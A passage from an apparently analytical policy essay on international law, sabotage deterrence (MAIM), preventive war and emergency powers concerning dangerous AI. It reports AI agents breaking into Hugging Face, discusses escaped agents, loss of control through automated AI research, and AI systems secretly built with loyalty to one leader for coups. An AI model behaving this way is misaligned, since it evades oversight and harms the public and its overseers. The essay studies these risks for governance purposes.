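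The treaty could still have some legal effect among its members. States can consent to foreign military action on their territory, and the African Union's founding treaty gives the union a right to intervene in member states to stop genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. Lawyers dispute whether such consent remains valid if the government objects when the troops arrive. The ban on aggressive force is also a peremptory norm, a rule that states cannot set aside by treaty. Article XII would have a stronger legal basis if each party agreed to specific measures at named sites, such as disabling a data centre that had refused inspection. The parties could also keep their promise not to retaliate against one another for a justified action.

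The treaty could not authorise force against a state that had not joined. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, an agreement cannot impose obligations on a state outside it without that state's consent. Under Article 103 of the UN Charter, a member's Charter obligations also prevail over its obligations under other agreements. If the coalition bombed a data centre in a state outside the treaty, that state could claim to be the victim of an armed attack and ask its allies for help.

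A lawful version of the treaty would need the Security Council to authorise each use of force against a state outside it. Authorisation would be more realistic than it is now, because the treaty assumes that the United States and China already agree. They would still have to persuade Russia, France and the United Kingdom not to veto it.

### Data centres as targets

A state with a right to use force must also obey the law of armed conflict, which binds attackers and defenders equally. How that law applies to data centres became a practical question on 1 March 2026, when Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. A drone strike also damaged one in Bahrain, possibly by hitting something nearby. People in the Emirates lost access to banking and delivery apps, and the centres there were still not working normally ten days later.

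An attacker may target only military objectives. An object qualifies if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying or disabling it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* explains that a data centre meets this test if an enemy's forces use it to process intelligence or run military AI. A contract between its owner and the military is not enough. Past use of the data centre to train a military model is also not enough if the armed forces no longer use the building and do not plan to.

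The attacker must establish this before firing, and under the prevailing view it must treat the building as civilian if in doubt. Iranian state television said Iran had attacked the centres "to identify the role" they played in supporting the enemy's military activities. If that was the real reason, Iran attacked the centres before it had established their role.

Most commercial data centres serve many customers, and states disagree about how to count damage to civilian customers' servers. The United States and Israel treat the whole of a building as a military objective if it cannot be attacked in parts, so an attacker need not count that damage. The International Committee of the Red Cross would count it when judging whether civilian harm was excessive. Under both views, an attacker must consider foreseeable physical harm elsewhere, such as the deaths of patients whose hospital lost its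 records. Inconvenience, such as losing access to a banking app for a day, does not count.

Writers disagree about whether Iran's attacks were lawful. Moffet and Travers, in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, consider them likely war crimes. They found no indication that armed forces were using the data centres, and they argue that a bomb cannot destroy military servers while sparing civilian ones in the same building. According to Just Security, the public evidence is too thin for a final judgment. That caution is justified because Iran may have had unpublished intelligence, but Iran's stated purpose weakens its case. Moffet and Travers also report that US and Israeli forces bombed at least two data centres in Tehran on 5 March. They lack the information to judge those strikes but warn that such attacks risk being indiscriminate.

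These rules could forbid a strike against dangerous AI even if Article 51 allowed it. A data centre would probably be a military objective if a rival's armed forces were training a system for use in war there, but it would not be one if a company were training a commercial model, however dangerous the model. The machines running an escaped agent are harder to classify. Even if the agent is causing mass deaths, it may not belong to anyone's armed forces, so the machines may not contribute to "military action". If the building also held a hospital group's records, then on the Red Cross's view the attacker would have to use a cyber operation against the agent's machines instead of a bomb wherever that was feasible.

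Governments that host military AI must also take feasible precautions to protect civilians from the effects of an attack. Moffet and Travers argue that this means physically separating military computing from civilian data centres. South Korea already keeps sensitive defence documents and operational plans in a dedicated military centre. When North Korea attacked the centre in 2017, civilian data and services were unaffected.

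## Sabotage, deterrence and the risk of escalation

A strike on a rival's AI laboratory would almost certainly be unlawful if the rival had attacked nobody, but a government that feared for its survival might order one anyway. The best-known proposal for managing this danger is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang set out in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). It would make the threat of sabotage a standing policy, so that any state trying to gain dominance through AI would have to expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War balance in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return.

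### The case for MAIM

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to MAIM's critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that a state with the only superintelligent system could develop new weapons far faster than anyone else and might even find a way to disarm its rivals' nuclear forces. They add that its promises would not reassure those rivals. Russia, for example, would not rely on an American assurance that the system was only for peaceful purposes.

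Hendrycks and Khoja are most worried about "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help and so produce ever better AI researchers. A country that started this process a few months before its rivals might finish it with an overwhelming advantage. It might also lose control of the result, because humans would oversee very little of the work. Even its allies would then have reason to want the project stopped.

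Rivals also have the means to stop a frontier AI project. Training requires billions of dollars' worth of hardware, housed in data centres so large and hot that they are difficult to put underground. Security at most laboratories is lax, and the supply chains for advanced chips are fragile. A government could begin by spying, then secretly corrupt a training run, openly attack the computers, bomb the data centre or its power supply, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Starting with the milder steps gives the other side a chance to back down.

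A government that expects all this has less to gain from racing for dominance, which could waste a huge investment and provoke a nuclear-armed enemy. It therefore has a reason to negotiate and to avoid the most alarming kinds of research. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that mutual vulnerability will eventually lead to inspections and enforceable agreements.

Mazarr points out in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the Cold War stayed peaceful because neither side could strike first and escape retaliation, whereas MAIM depends on a readiness to strike first. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this difference from nuclear deterrence and compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. That comparison is not very reassuring, because Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with, while the United States and China both have them.

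### Whether anyone would see the danger in time

A threat works best when its target knows what would trigger it and the state making the threat can tell when that has happened. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, argue that MAIM meets neither condition. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but AI advances in small steps, none of which seems to justify an attack. A government could also spread its AI training across many sites or conceal it. Even a spy who found the right data centre might not be able to tell how dangerous the model was.

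Hendrycks and Khoja reply that there is a usable red line, which a state crosses when a huge fleet of AI systems starts designing the next generation without humans. They say most projections put superintelligence months or years after that point, which gives rivals time to respond. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) considers this margin too thin. This self-improvement might move faster than rivals could detect it, and a state that waited for it to start would be reacting at the last possible moment. Developers cannot reliably predict how good their next model will be at finding software flaws, and a foreign government would know even less.

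Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that red lines can be vague. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested how destructive the attack would have to be. But everyone would know if the American power grid failed, whereas under MAIM a rival could be unsure both where the line was and whether anybody had crossed it.

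Inspections would reduce the second uncertainty, and under the original proposal the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand them. MIRI calls this circular, because a state needs inspections to know when to carry out its threat and a believable threat to get the inspections. MIRI would draw the line earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, which outsiders can monitor more easily. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues similarly limits the size of training runs. But an early line would also delay useful AI.

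### Whether sabotage would work

Deterrence by denial persuades a government that its project will fail, while deterrence by punishment persuades it that even success would leave it worse off. MAIM relies mainly on denial, which MIRI notes is usually more stable.

MIRI doubts that sabotage could do more than delay a project. Engineers watch a model's performance closely during training and can go back to an earlier saved version if somebody corrupts it. Even Stuxnet probably affected only 11% of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises MIRI describes, the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed the projects but didn't stop them. These exercises are weak evidence, since there were few of them and their results depended on the organisers' assumptions about the attacks. Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor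 China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, give another reason why the threat of sabotage might fail. A government would lose its programme whether it gave it up or rivals sabotaged it, so it may as well continue. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still be useful against a determined rival. The rival would have to spend time and money on protection, and might choose less alarming research methods. If it ignored every warning, it would reveal its intentions.

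These benefits are real but much smaller than the original promise that no power would dare make the attempt. A delay is valuable mainly if governments use it to reach an agreement. If they don't, they may feel pressure to move from denial to punishment, for instance by attacking a rival's power stations.

### How sabotage could lead to war

MAIM could keep the peace only if the victim of sabotage showed restraint. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that China could count on American restraint, because the 2018 US nuclear posture review said that America might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might rather risk American domination than nuclear war, in which case their threat of sabotage would not be credible.

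Sabotage could escalate even if both governments believed at every step that they were defending themselves. Suppose malware destroys the cooling system at an American training site. Officials in Washington would have to decide quickly whether this was a limited act or the start of a wider assault. They might disable a Chinese data centre in return and move their own project to a protected military base. China could see the move as preparation for a final push to complete the project, and bomb the base before work resumed.

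The victim might also retaliate against the wrong country. Wildeford and Delaney note that an advanced AI could imitate another state's coding style and methods. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does not depend on identifying the attacker, because the risk of sabotage discourages a project whoever the saboteur might be. That is a good answer about deterrence, but it does not make mistaken retaliation after an attack less likely.

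Their broader reply is that critics blame MAIM for dangers that come with any race to superintelligence. Rivals would spy on one another and fear sudden breakthroughs even if nobody had proposed the doctrine. This is true, but a doctrine can still make those fears worse. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues warn of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side studies the other's research with near paranoia and could start a war over an ambiguous sign. The case for MAIM depends on whether the threat of sabotage would prevent bids for dominance more often than it would provoke attacks.

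### An example with two states

Suppose that two rivals, North and South, each have an AI project and must decide whether to attack the other's project without knowing what the other will do. On an invented scale, each government values the present balance of power at 6 and domination by the other at 0. Attacking alone is worth 4, because it removes the threat but risks a war. A state that holds back and is attacked gets 1. If both attack, each gets 2.

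Let *p* be the probability that the rival will achieve dominance if nobody attacks, and *r* the probability that the rival will attack. The expected values are:

- Holding back: 6 × (1 − *p*) × (1 − *r*) + *r*
- Attacking: 4 × (1 − *r*) + 2 × *r*

| Chance that the rival achieves dominance (*p*) | Attacking is better if the chance of a rival attack (*r*) is above |
|---|---|
| 0% | 67% |
| 17% | 50% |
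| 25% | 33% |
| 33% | 0% |
| 50% | Attacking is better whatever the rival does |

If North does not fear domination at all, it should attack only if it is fairly sure that South is about to. As the fear of domination grows, a much weaker suspicion is enough to justify attacking. In the last row, both states attack and get 2 each, although they would have expected 3 each if both had held back. This can happen even if neither state is aggressive, because North may attack only because it thinks South is afraid of North.

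A policy of MAIM changes both probabilities. If it works as Hendrycks and Khoja hope, it makes bids for dominance rarer, so *p* falls. But it also gives each government more reason to expect an attack, so *r* rises. Suppose *p* starts at 25% and *r* at 20%, so both states hold back. The policy then cuts *p* to 17%. If *r* rises to 40%, they still hold back, but if it rises to 55%, both attack.

Protecting AI projects would also have mixed effects. If better defences reduced the value of attacking alone from 4 to 3, then with *p* at 25% a state would attack only if it thought the chance of a rival attack was above 60%, rather than 33%. For similar reasons, Mazarr favours hiding, dispersing and hardening AI facilities. But the same defences could protect a bid for dominance, and Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid any hardening that rivals would see as a drastic escalation.

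The example leaves out the possibility that an AI system destroys both states. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows mathematically that this shared danger can fail to restrain them. If a catastrophe would hurt a player just as much whether or not that player had joined the race, waiting offers no protection and the harm does not affect the decision. The players may then race even though they expect to lose by it. Root (2026) is more hopeful, finding in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* that shared risks could create conditions for cooperation. A shared danger probably helps only if a state can make the catastrophe less likely by holding back.

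### How likely a preventive attack is

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) used research on past preventive wars to examine whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make such wars more likely. By AGI they mean AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks. They identify the variables that create pressure for an attack and apply them to three scenarios.

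The likelihood of an attack depends most on what leaders believe. The newsletter Import AI reports that an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive economic growth and a decisive military advantage, and if they think the change will be rapid and the first country to develop AGI will keep its lead. A government would also have to believe that the attack would work and have consequences it could accept.

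Burdette and Demelash conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, and that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. The later version of their paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, retains both findings. A plausible reason for the second finding is that a state that already had AGI could use it to weaken retaliation, while a state trying to catch up would be attacking a stronger opponent based on uncertain intelligence.

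The early nuclear age supports the low estimate. The United States had the only atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949. Some Americans wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it built a bomb, but President Truman did not. In 1963 and 1964 American officials considered attacking China's nuclear sites and sounded out Moscow about joint action. They decided against an attack, and China tested a bomb in October 1964. The countries whose nuclear programmes have been bombed, such as Iraq, Syria and Iran, had no nuclear weapons. An attack can also backfire, as when Iraq responded to the bombing of Osirak by expanding its nuclear weapons work in secret.

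Leaders may be more willing to start a preventive war over superintelligence than the nuclear record suggests, because a first atomic bomb did not threaten to make every other country's weapons useless. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make such a war less likely. But it notes that the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and suggests that leaders might do so again if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself rapidly.

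*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that, in exercises run by RAND, participants who thought AGI would favour whoever got it first wanted a more aggressive response, even though this meant bypassing the US government's normal procedures.

American analysts now discuss such intervention openly. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, advises policymakers to rehearse when and how America might block a Chinese AGI project. Its author also raised the possibility of strikes on data centres. *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, calls this a proposal to strike, which goes further than the report's formal recommendation. The CNAS report is cautious about what AGI would achieve, arguing that a state would still have to turn the technology into weapons, wealth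 and influence, and that this could prove unworkable.

Mazarr likewise expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and at different times in different fields, so no single moment would give one state complete control. If leaders shared this expectation, they would have little reason to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja think states cannot base their security on that assumption while leading AI companies are planning for recursion.

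### Promises that a rival could believe

As an alternative to MAIM, Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. In the two-state example, a believable promise would lower *r*. He would support the promise with better intelligence, enough investment to avoid falling far behind, and preparations to withstand attacks and accidents. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also puts resilience ahead of winning the race or slowing down rivals.

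A leading state could also lower *p* by promising not to use AI to threaten other countries' survival. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) gives two reasons why rivals might not believe such a promise from the United States. The country might stop caring about its reputation for keeping its word if AI made it overwhelmingly powerful, and its leaders or their aims might change. Spending money to show good faith would prove little, because an aggressive government would spend the same amount to gain time.

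Patell and Guest see more promise in an escrow arrangement, in which the United States would hand over assets and lose them if it broke its commitment. If it kept the commitment, it would get them back. But world domination might be worth more than any deposit. They also suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how American models should behave. This would send a signal even though the rules would be fairly easy to change, and it might matter that the signal came from companies. Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from Google's DeepMind, as evidence of American state power.

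No such measure would fully reassure a rival that was certain America could and would dominate it. Patell and Guest point out that real rivals are unlikely to be certain, so several partial measures might be enough to keep them from attacking. Sharing the benefits of AI could help too. The model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* includes a level of sharing at which players no longer have a reason to race recklessly.

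### Inspections and hotlines

Mutual inspection would let governments rely less on promises. Hendrycks and Khoja mention AI-assisted inspections of data centres and technology that verifies where chips are. But inspectors would have to show both that a country's known systems were safe and that it had no secret ones. Patell and Guest think ruling out secret systems might require tracking much of the country's computing power, which few governments would welcome.

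*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* finds that inspection slows the AI race during development but adds instability at the final "breakout" stage. This is plausible, since a government that learns from an inspector that its rival is almost finished also learns that it is running out of time. An inspection agreement should therefore settle in advance what happens after an alarming discovery, such as an automatic pause by both sides.

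So far, the American and Chinese governments have agreed on less demanding measures. At the end of President Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents and a dialogue on "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that China's State Council confirmed both the next day but called the technology AI. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries also expected to share good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

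Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying they agreed that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. Outsiders therefore cannot tell what either leader thinks he promised. The agreement Bessent described also would not restrain a human commander who decided to sabotage a laboratory.

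The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026) describes a September declaration in which 22 political leaders proposed that governments report serious incidents to one another and that the UN consider creating a body to set standards and verify compliance. The United States and China did not sign it, and Trump has since said he opposes any "globalist regulation" of the technology.

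The Tribune also notes that the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow worked because both sides knew what a nuclear incident looked like. The United States and China have no shared definition of an AI incident. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, technology policy specialist Paul Triolo suggests that one trigger for a call could be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to systems in either country. A quick call could stop the victim from mistaking an accident for a state attack. But Triolo adds that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents. If the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July had broken into a Chinese company instead, Washington could not have explained the attack to Beijing until OpenAI traced it about a week later.

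## Preventing the misuse of emergency powers

A government that can shut down a dangerous AI system within hours can also shut down a harmless one. Officials might do so because the developer had criticised them or because a rival firm had asked them to. They might also keep the power long after the danger had passed.

### How officials could misuse the power

A shutdown order would be an effective way for a government to punish a developer that criticized it. Courts disagreed about whether Anthropic's designation as a supply-chain risk was retaliation for criticism. Anthropic lost government business because of that designation, but a developer that was shut down could lose all its customers at once. Even the possibility of a shutdown might therefore deter companies from criticizing the government. The Israel Democracy Institute reports that Narendra Modi's government in India has used other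 emergency powers selectively, particularly in states run by opposition parties.

A shutdown also helps the developer's competitors. According to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), some AI developers donated heavily to President Trump or his projects while lobbying for exemptions from regulation. No public evidence shows that favouritism caused the June 2026 order against Anthropic, which followed a report from one of the company's investors. But a less scrupulous rival could send officials a similar report, and if the resulting order were secret, outsiders could not check its basis.

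Officials may also want the model for themselves. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to get an unrestricted Claude. An emergency order could achieve the same thing more quietly, because officials who seized a model's weights as evidence would also have a working copy.

Officials might prolong an emergency without any bad motive, because they will be blamed if something goes wrong after they end it but usually risk nothing by renewing it.

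### National emergencies that never end

American law has a rule against permanent emergencies, but it has largely failed. In 1973 a Senate committee found four outdated national emergencies still in effect, including Franklin Roosevelt's bank emergency of 1933, as Becky Little recounts for History.com. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which ended all four. The act lets a president declare a new emergency at will, but the emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it.

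*The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* (Goitein, 2025) counts 137 statutory provisions that an emergency declaration makes available. They cover subjects from military deployment to agriculture, and some would let the president take over communications facilities or freeze Americans' assets without a judge's approval.

The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists 91 declarations up to June 2026. Judging by its notes on each one, at least 47 were still in force. Of these, 24 had lasted more than ten years and 12 more than twenty. The oldest, from November 1979, concerns Iranian government property.

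Most of the 47 emergencies support sanctions on foreign governments, criminals or terrorists. Their age does not prove abuse, but it does show that a yearly deadline achieves little if the president can extend it with a short notice. In September 2026, President Trump renewed the emergency declared after the 11 September 2001 attacks, the 25th year in a row it had been renewed (Truthout, *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row*). Julie Myers Wood, a former Treasury official, said that "letting the authority lapse was unthinkable and reopening it was problematic".

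Congress is supposed to consider every six months whether to end each emergency, but it rarely does. The 1976 act let the two houses end an emergency without the president's signature. Diamond (2026), in *One Emergency After Another*, explains that a 1983 Supreme Court ruling made this unconstitutional, so Congress now needs a two-thirds majority in each house to overcome a veto. In 2019 Congress voted twice to end the emergency that Trump had declared to build a border wall, but he vetoed both resolutions and Congress failed to override him. The COVID-19 emergency is the only one on the Brennan Center's list that Congress ended, and President Biden signed that resolution.

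Two of the US national emergencies still in effect are relevant to AI. One, declared in August 2001, kept export regulations in force after the statute authorizing them expired. Congress passed a replacement in 2018, yet President Trump renewed the emergency in August 2025. The other, declared in April 2015, concerns malicious hacking from abroad. President Biden drew on it for his 2023 order on AI, so a president facing a foreign AI attack might not need to declare a new one.

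Recent presidents have also used emergency powers to get around Congress. Goitein writes that unlawful crossings were near a 40-year low when Trump declared the border emergency in 2019. Trump said at the time, "I didn't need to do this. But I'd rather do it much faster." Biden tried to forgive student debt under an emergency power in 2022, and the Supreme Court stopped him. In his second term, Trump declared nine national emergencies in eight months, compared with Biden's eleven in four years.

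One of the nine emergency declarations was based on the claim that the country was producing too little energy. Diamond points out that the same administration was blocking wind farms, which makes little sense if the shortage was real. An AI emergency would be even easier to invent, because the public cannot see what a model did in a test the way it can see a power cut.

### What studies of other countries find

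*Unconstitutional States of Emergency* examines 853 declarations in many countries and classifies 115 of them, or about 13%, as unlawful. Autocratic governments were more likely than democratic ones to violate their constitutions. Violations were also more likely where a second chamber of parliament had to approve the declaration. This may simply be because a stricter constitution gives a government more rules to break, so the finding does not necessarily count against legislative approval as a safeguard. The 13% figure leaves out emergencies that were lawful but served a bad purpose.

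Lührmann and Rooney (2020), in *Autocratization by Decree*, call states of emergency ideal tools for eroding democratic institutions, because the leader appears to be acting within the constitution. An earlier version of their study, *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), used data on 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that democracies were 59% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. This increase is relative, so if a democracy's risk of erosion were normally 5%, it would be about 8% during an emergency.

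The study does not establish how much of the erosion is due to emergencies. Lührmann and Rooney compare emergencies to a fever, which can be a symptom of an illness and can also make it worse. A war may damage a democracy and also lead its government to declare an emergency. Leaders who already want more power are probably also quicker to declare one.

### Michigan and Pennsylvania after COVID-19

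American governors also have emergency powers, and some could apply to AI. In an October 2026 article for the Cato Institute, the legal scholar Kevin Frazier points out that many state laws meant for floods, fires and enemy attacks cover any "man-made" event that threatens life or property. After declaring an emergency, a governor can often suspend regulations, restrict movement and commandeer private property.

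Michigan had two emergency laws when the COVID-19 pandemic began. A 1976 law required the legislature's approval to extend an emergency beyond 28 days, while a 1945 law had no time limit. When the legislature refused to extend the emergency beyond April 2020, Governor Gretchen Whitmer continued it under the 1945 law. The state's supreme court struck that law down in October 2020 because it gave the governor too much legislative power. Officials could avoid a deadline in a new AI law just as easily if they could fall back on an older law without one.

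Until 2021, Pennsylvania's governor could renew a state of emergency every 90 days. The legislature voted in June 2020 to end the COVID-19 emergency, but the state's supreme court held that the governor could veto the resolution. In May 2021 voters amended the constitution so that an emergency expires after 21 days unless the legislature extends it. That August an emergency over opioid overdoses, which the governor had kept renewing since January 2018, lapsed because the legislature did not extend it. Kentucky, Ohio and other states also passed limits on their governors' emergency powers.

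Frazier objects that these reforms came after governors had used the powers, which made them reactive and needlessly partisan. Schwab (2026) goes further, arguing that many legislatures overcorrected and stripped governors of powers that had developed over two centuries. Schwab distinguishes "structural disablements", which paralyse a government's response, from "principled constraints", which make the government more accountable but leave it able to act. On this view, most of the post-pandemic limits are disablements. This distinction also helps in judging AI safeguards. A rule that stops officials from acting in the first hours needs a much better justification than one that requires them to explain their measures and end them.

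### When fewer people can refuse an order

On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in South Korea and sent soldiers to the parliament. Lawmakers got inside anyway, and less than three hours after the announcement 190 of them voted unanimously to end martial law. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April, it credited the quick vote partly to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly.

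AI systems might have carried out the same orders without hesitating. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that anyone seizing power has so far needed many people to cooperate, and that advanced AI could remove this need. They describe how a leader might deploy AI systems loyal only to him, how somebody might secretly build such loyalty into a system that others trust, and how a small group might gain sole access to the most capable models. Emergency powers could help create that last situation. If officials took a frontier model off the market but kept it for themselves, the executive would have abilities that the legislature, courts and public lacked.

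The same concern applies to everyday government. LawAI's *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* observes that the people who carry out the president's orders today sometimes resist because their incentives differ from his. Replacing them with AI could remove that check without any change in the law.

Rozenshtein (2025) argues in *The Unitary Artificial Executive* that emergencies used to limit themselves because wars ended and crises receded, but that AI could give adversaries a permanent ability to attack. He imagines a foreign adversary using AI to attack the power grid and other infrastructure. Within hours, the president invokes emergency economic powers and the Defense Production Act, and AI systems begin monitoring all network traffic and screening financial transactions. The surveillance continues even though the crisis may be over in 48 hours. Rozenshtein adds that the president's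 own AI systems might soon help decide what counts as an emergency.

Officials' willingness to refuse abusive orders has never been a dependable check on emergency powers. During the Second World War, for example, American officials interned more than 100,000 people of Japanese descent. An AI system trained to refuse unlawful orders might be a better check than some of those officials were, but only as long as the government could not remove that training. US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has already wanted Anthropic to drop limits that covered mass surveillance. A law on AI emergencies therefore needs to stop officials from taking a model for their own use, even if they have good grounds for shutting it down.

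### Independent findings of fact

Frazier wants legislatures to set rules for emergency powers before an AI emergency tempts anyone to abuse those powers. He would require objective findings before a governor declares an emergency, the legislature's approval soon afterwards, a fixed expiry date, and a limited list of permitted measures. He wrote these proposals mainly with governors in mind, but they would also suit a federal law.

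The objective findings he calls for would have to be verifiable. Public anxiety would not be enough, and neither would a developer's internal warning that no outsider had examined. The findings could come from a technical body independent of the company involved. He cites the Model State Emergency Powers Act as a precedent, since it directs governors to consult the public health authority before declaring an emergency. This safeguard mainly prevents invented emergencies, including those meant to punish a critic or help a competitor.

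The technical body would also have to be independent of the officials who want to act. That is difficult in the United States at present. The Brennan Center reports that the administration cut the staff of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials. The AI Kill Switch Act would have the secretary act through the same agency, whose technical staff could not easily contradict someone with the power to dismiss them. A better arrangement would give the experts fixed terms, direct access to the developer's records and a duty to publish any disagreement.

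Independent findings delay action more than the other safeguards because Frazier places them before the declaration. Investigating a complicated incident may take days, and in an attack like the one on Hugging Face, the first good evidence may be a warning from inside the developer. It would be safer to let officials order a short halt based on such a warning and have the technical body confirm or reject the facts within a few days. This would weaken protection against false alarms only briefly.

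### Expiry and renewal by the legislature

An expiry date prevents a temporary measure from becoming permanent. It does not delay the initial response, but it could interrupt a justified shutdown if the legislature were slow to renew the measure. A firm deadline can restrain even a president with a broad view of his powers. In August 2025, Trump took control of the police in Washington, D.C., under a law that limited his control to 30 days unless Congress agreed to extend it. He threatened to declare a national emergency if Congress did not. As Goitein points out, none of the 137 emergency provisions gives a president authority over that police force, and his control ended after 30 days.

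Who can renew an emergency measure matters more than how many days it lasts. Frazier proposes that a declaration end unless the legislature approves it within a short period, such as 14 days, and that each renewal require a new vote and new evidence. An emergency under the National Emergencies Act continues if Congress does nothing, whereas a declaration under Frazier's rule would end without a bill that the governor could veto. Requiring new evidence would also stop officials from reissuing an expired order on the old facts.

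Proposals for similar limits on the president have support from both left and right. The New Republic's *Congress Needs to Rein in Presidential Emergency Powers Now* describes bills from 2022 that would have ended a national emergency after 30 days unless Congress voted to continue it. Senators as far apart as Bernie Sanders and Mike Lee supported them. Also in 2022, the Cato Institute proposed a 90-day limit on new declarations under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. Somin's *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers* (2026) criticizes presidents for treating emergency powers as blank checks. According to EconoTimes' *Somin Urges Congress to Set Tighter Limits on U.S. Emergency Powers* (2026), he and the legal scholar Joshua Braver want short expiry periods, congressional approval and closer review by judges.

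None of these reforms has become law, and Diamond expects Trump to veto any bill that reduces his powers. Congress has a better chance with a new AI statute, because it can put the deadline in the bill that grants the power, and a president who wanted authority to shut down AI systems would have to accept both. The AI Kill Switch Act sets no expiry date for an order, and adding one would be a simple improvement.

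Legislative renewal may not restrain a governor whose party controls the legislature, and many state legislatures meet for only part of the year. If members could not assemble within 14 days, the rule would become the kind of disablement that Schwab criticises. The law should therefore recall them automatically when a governor declares an emergency and let them vote remotely if travel or communications fail. Legislatures can vote even in a crisis, as South Korea's parliament did at one in the morning with soldiers in the building.

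### A closed list of measures

A closed list specifies what officials may do in an AI emergency and forbids everything else. Frazier would leave out the most sweeping powers, such as commandeering property or suspending unrelated laws. Such a list is the most direct protection against a government that wants a model for its own use. It also stops officials from using an AI incident as an excuse for other aims.

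The American federal system has no such list. Diamond counts nearly 100 emergency provisions that carry no meaningful restriction beyond the declaration itself. One of them lifts limits on the president's power under the Defense Production Act to direct investment in domestic industry. A president who declared an emergency over an escaped AI agent could use that provision for a factory that had nothing to do with AI. After the 2020 election, according to Goitein, President Trump seriously considered using the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to seize voting machines, as one of his attorneys had urged.

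Listing the permitted measures in law would delay officials only if the list omitted one they needed, since they would then have to wait for the legislature. A complete ban on commandeering property could cause this problem, because officials may need temporary control of rented machines to remove copies of an escaped system. The law could allow that but forbid any official to run the system except to test or contain it. A court would be a suitable custodian for any seized weights, and officials should log each use of them.

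### Published reasons, fast review and compensation

Frazier's proposals do not cover everything that could go wrong after officials issue an order. A duty to publish reasons makes favouritism harder to hide, because other developers can compare their own models with the restricted one. The order of June 2026 was secret, so they had little to compare. Officials who have already established the facts can write a page of reasons in perhaps an hour. They can withhold a technical detail that would help attackers, give it to a judge at once, and publish it when the developer has fixed the flaw.

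Reasons also help judges detect a pretext. In 2019 the Supreme Court blocked a citizenship question on the US census because the government's explanation did not match the evidence. But courts often decline to review declarations of national emergency because they consider them political questions. Diamond proposes that judges take a "harder look" when a government has repeatedly abused emergency powers, for instance by holding evidentiary hearings and letting challengers obtain internal documents. This would be valuable in an AI case, where the facts are technical and the government holds much of the evidence.

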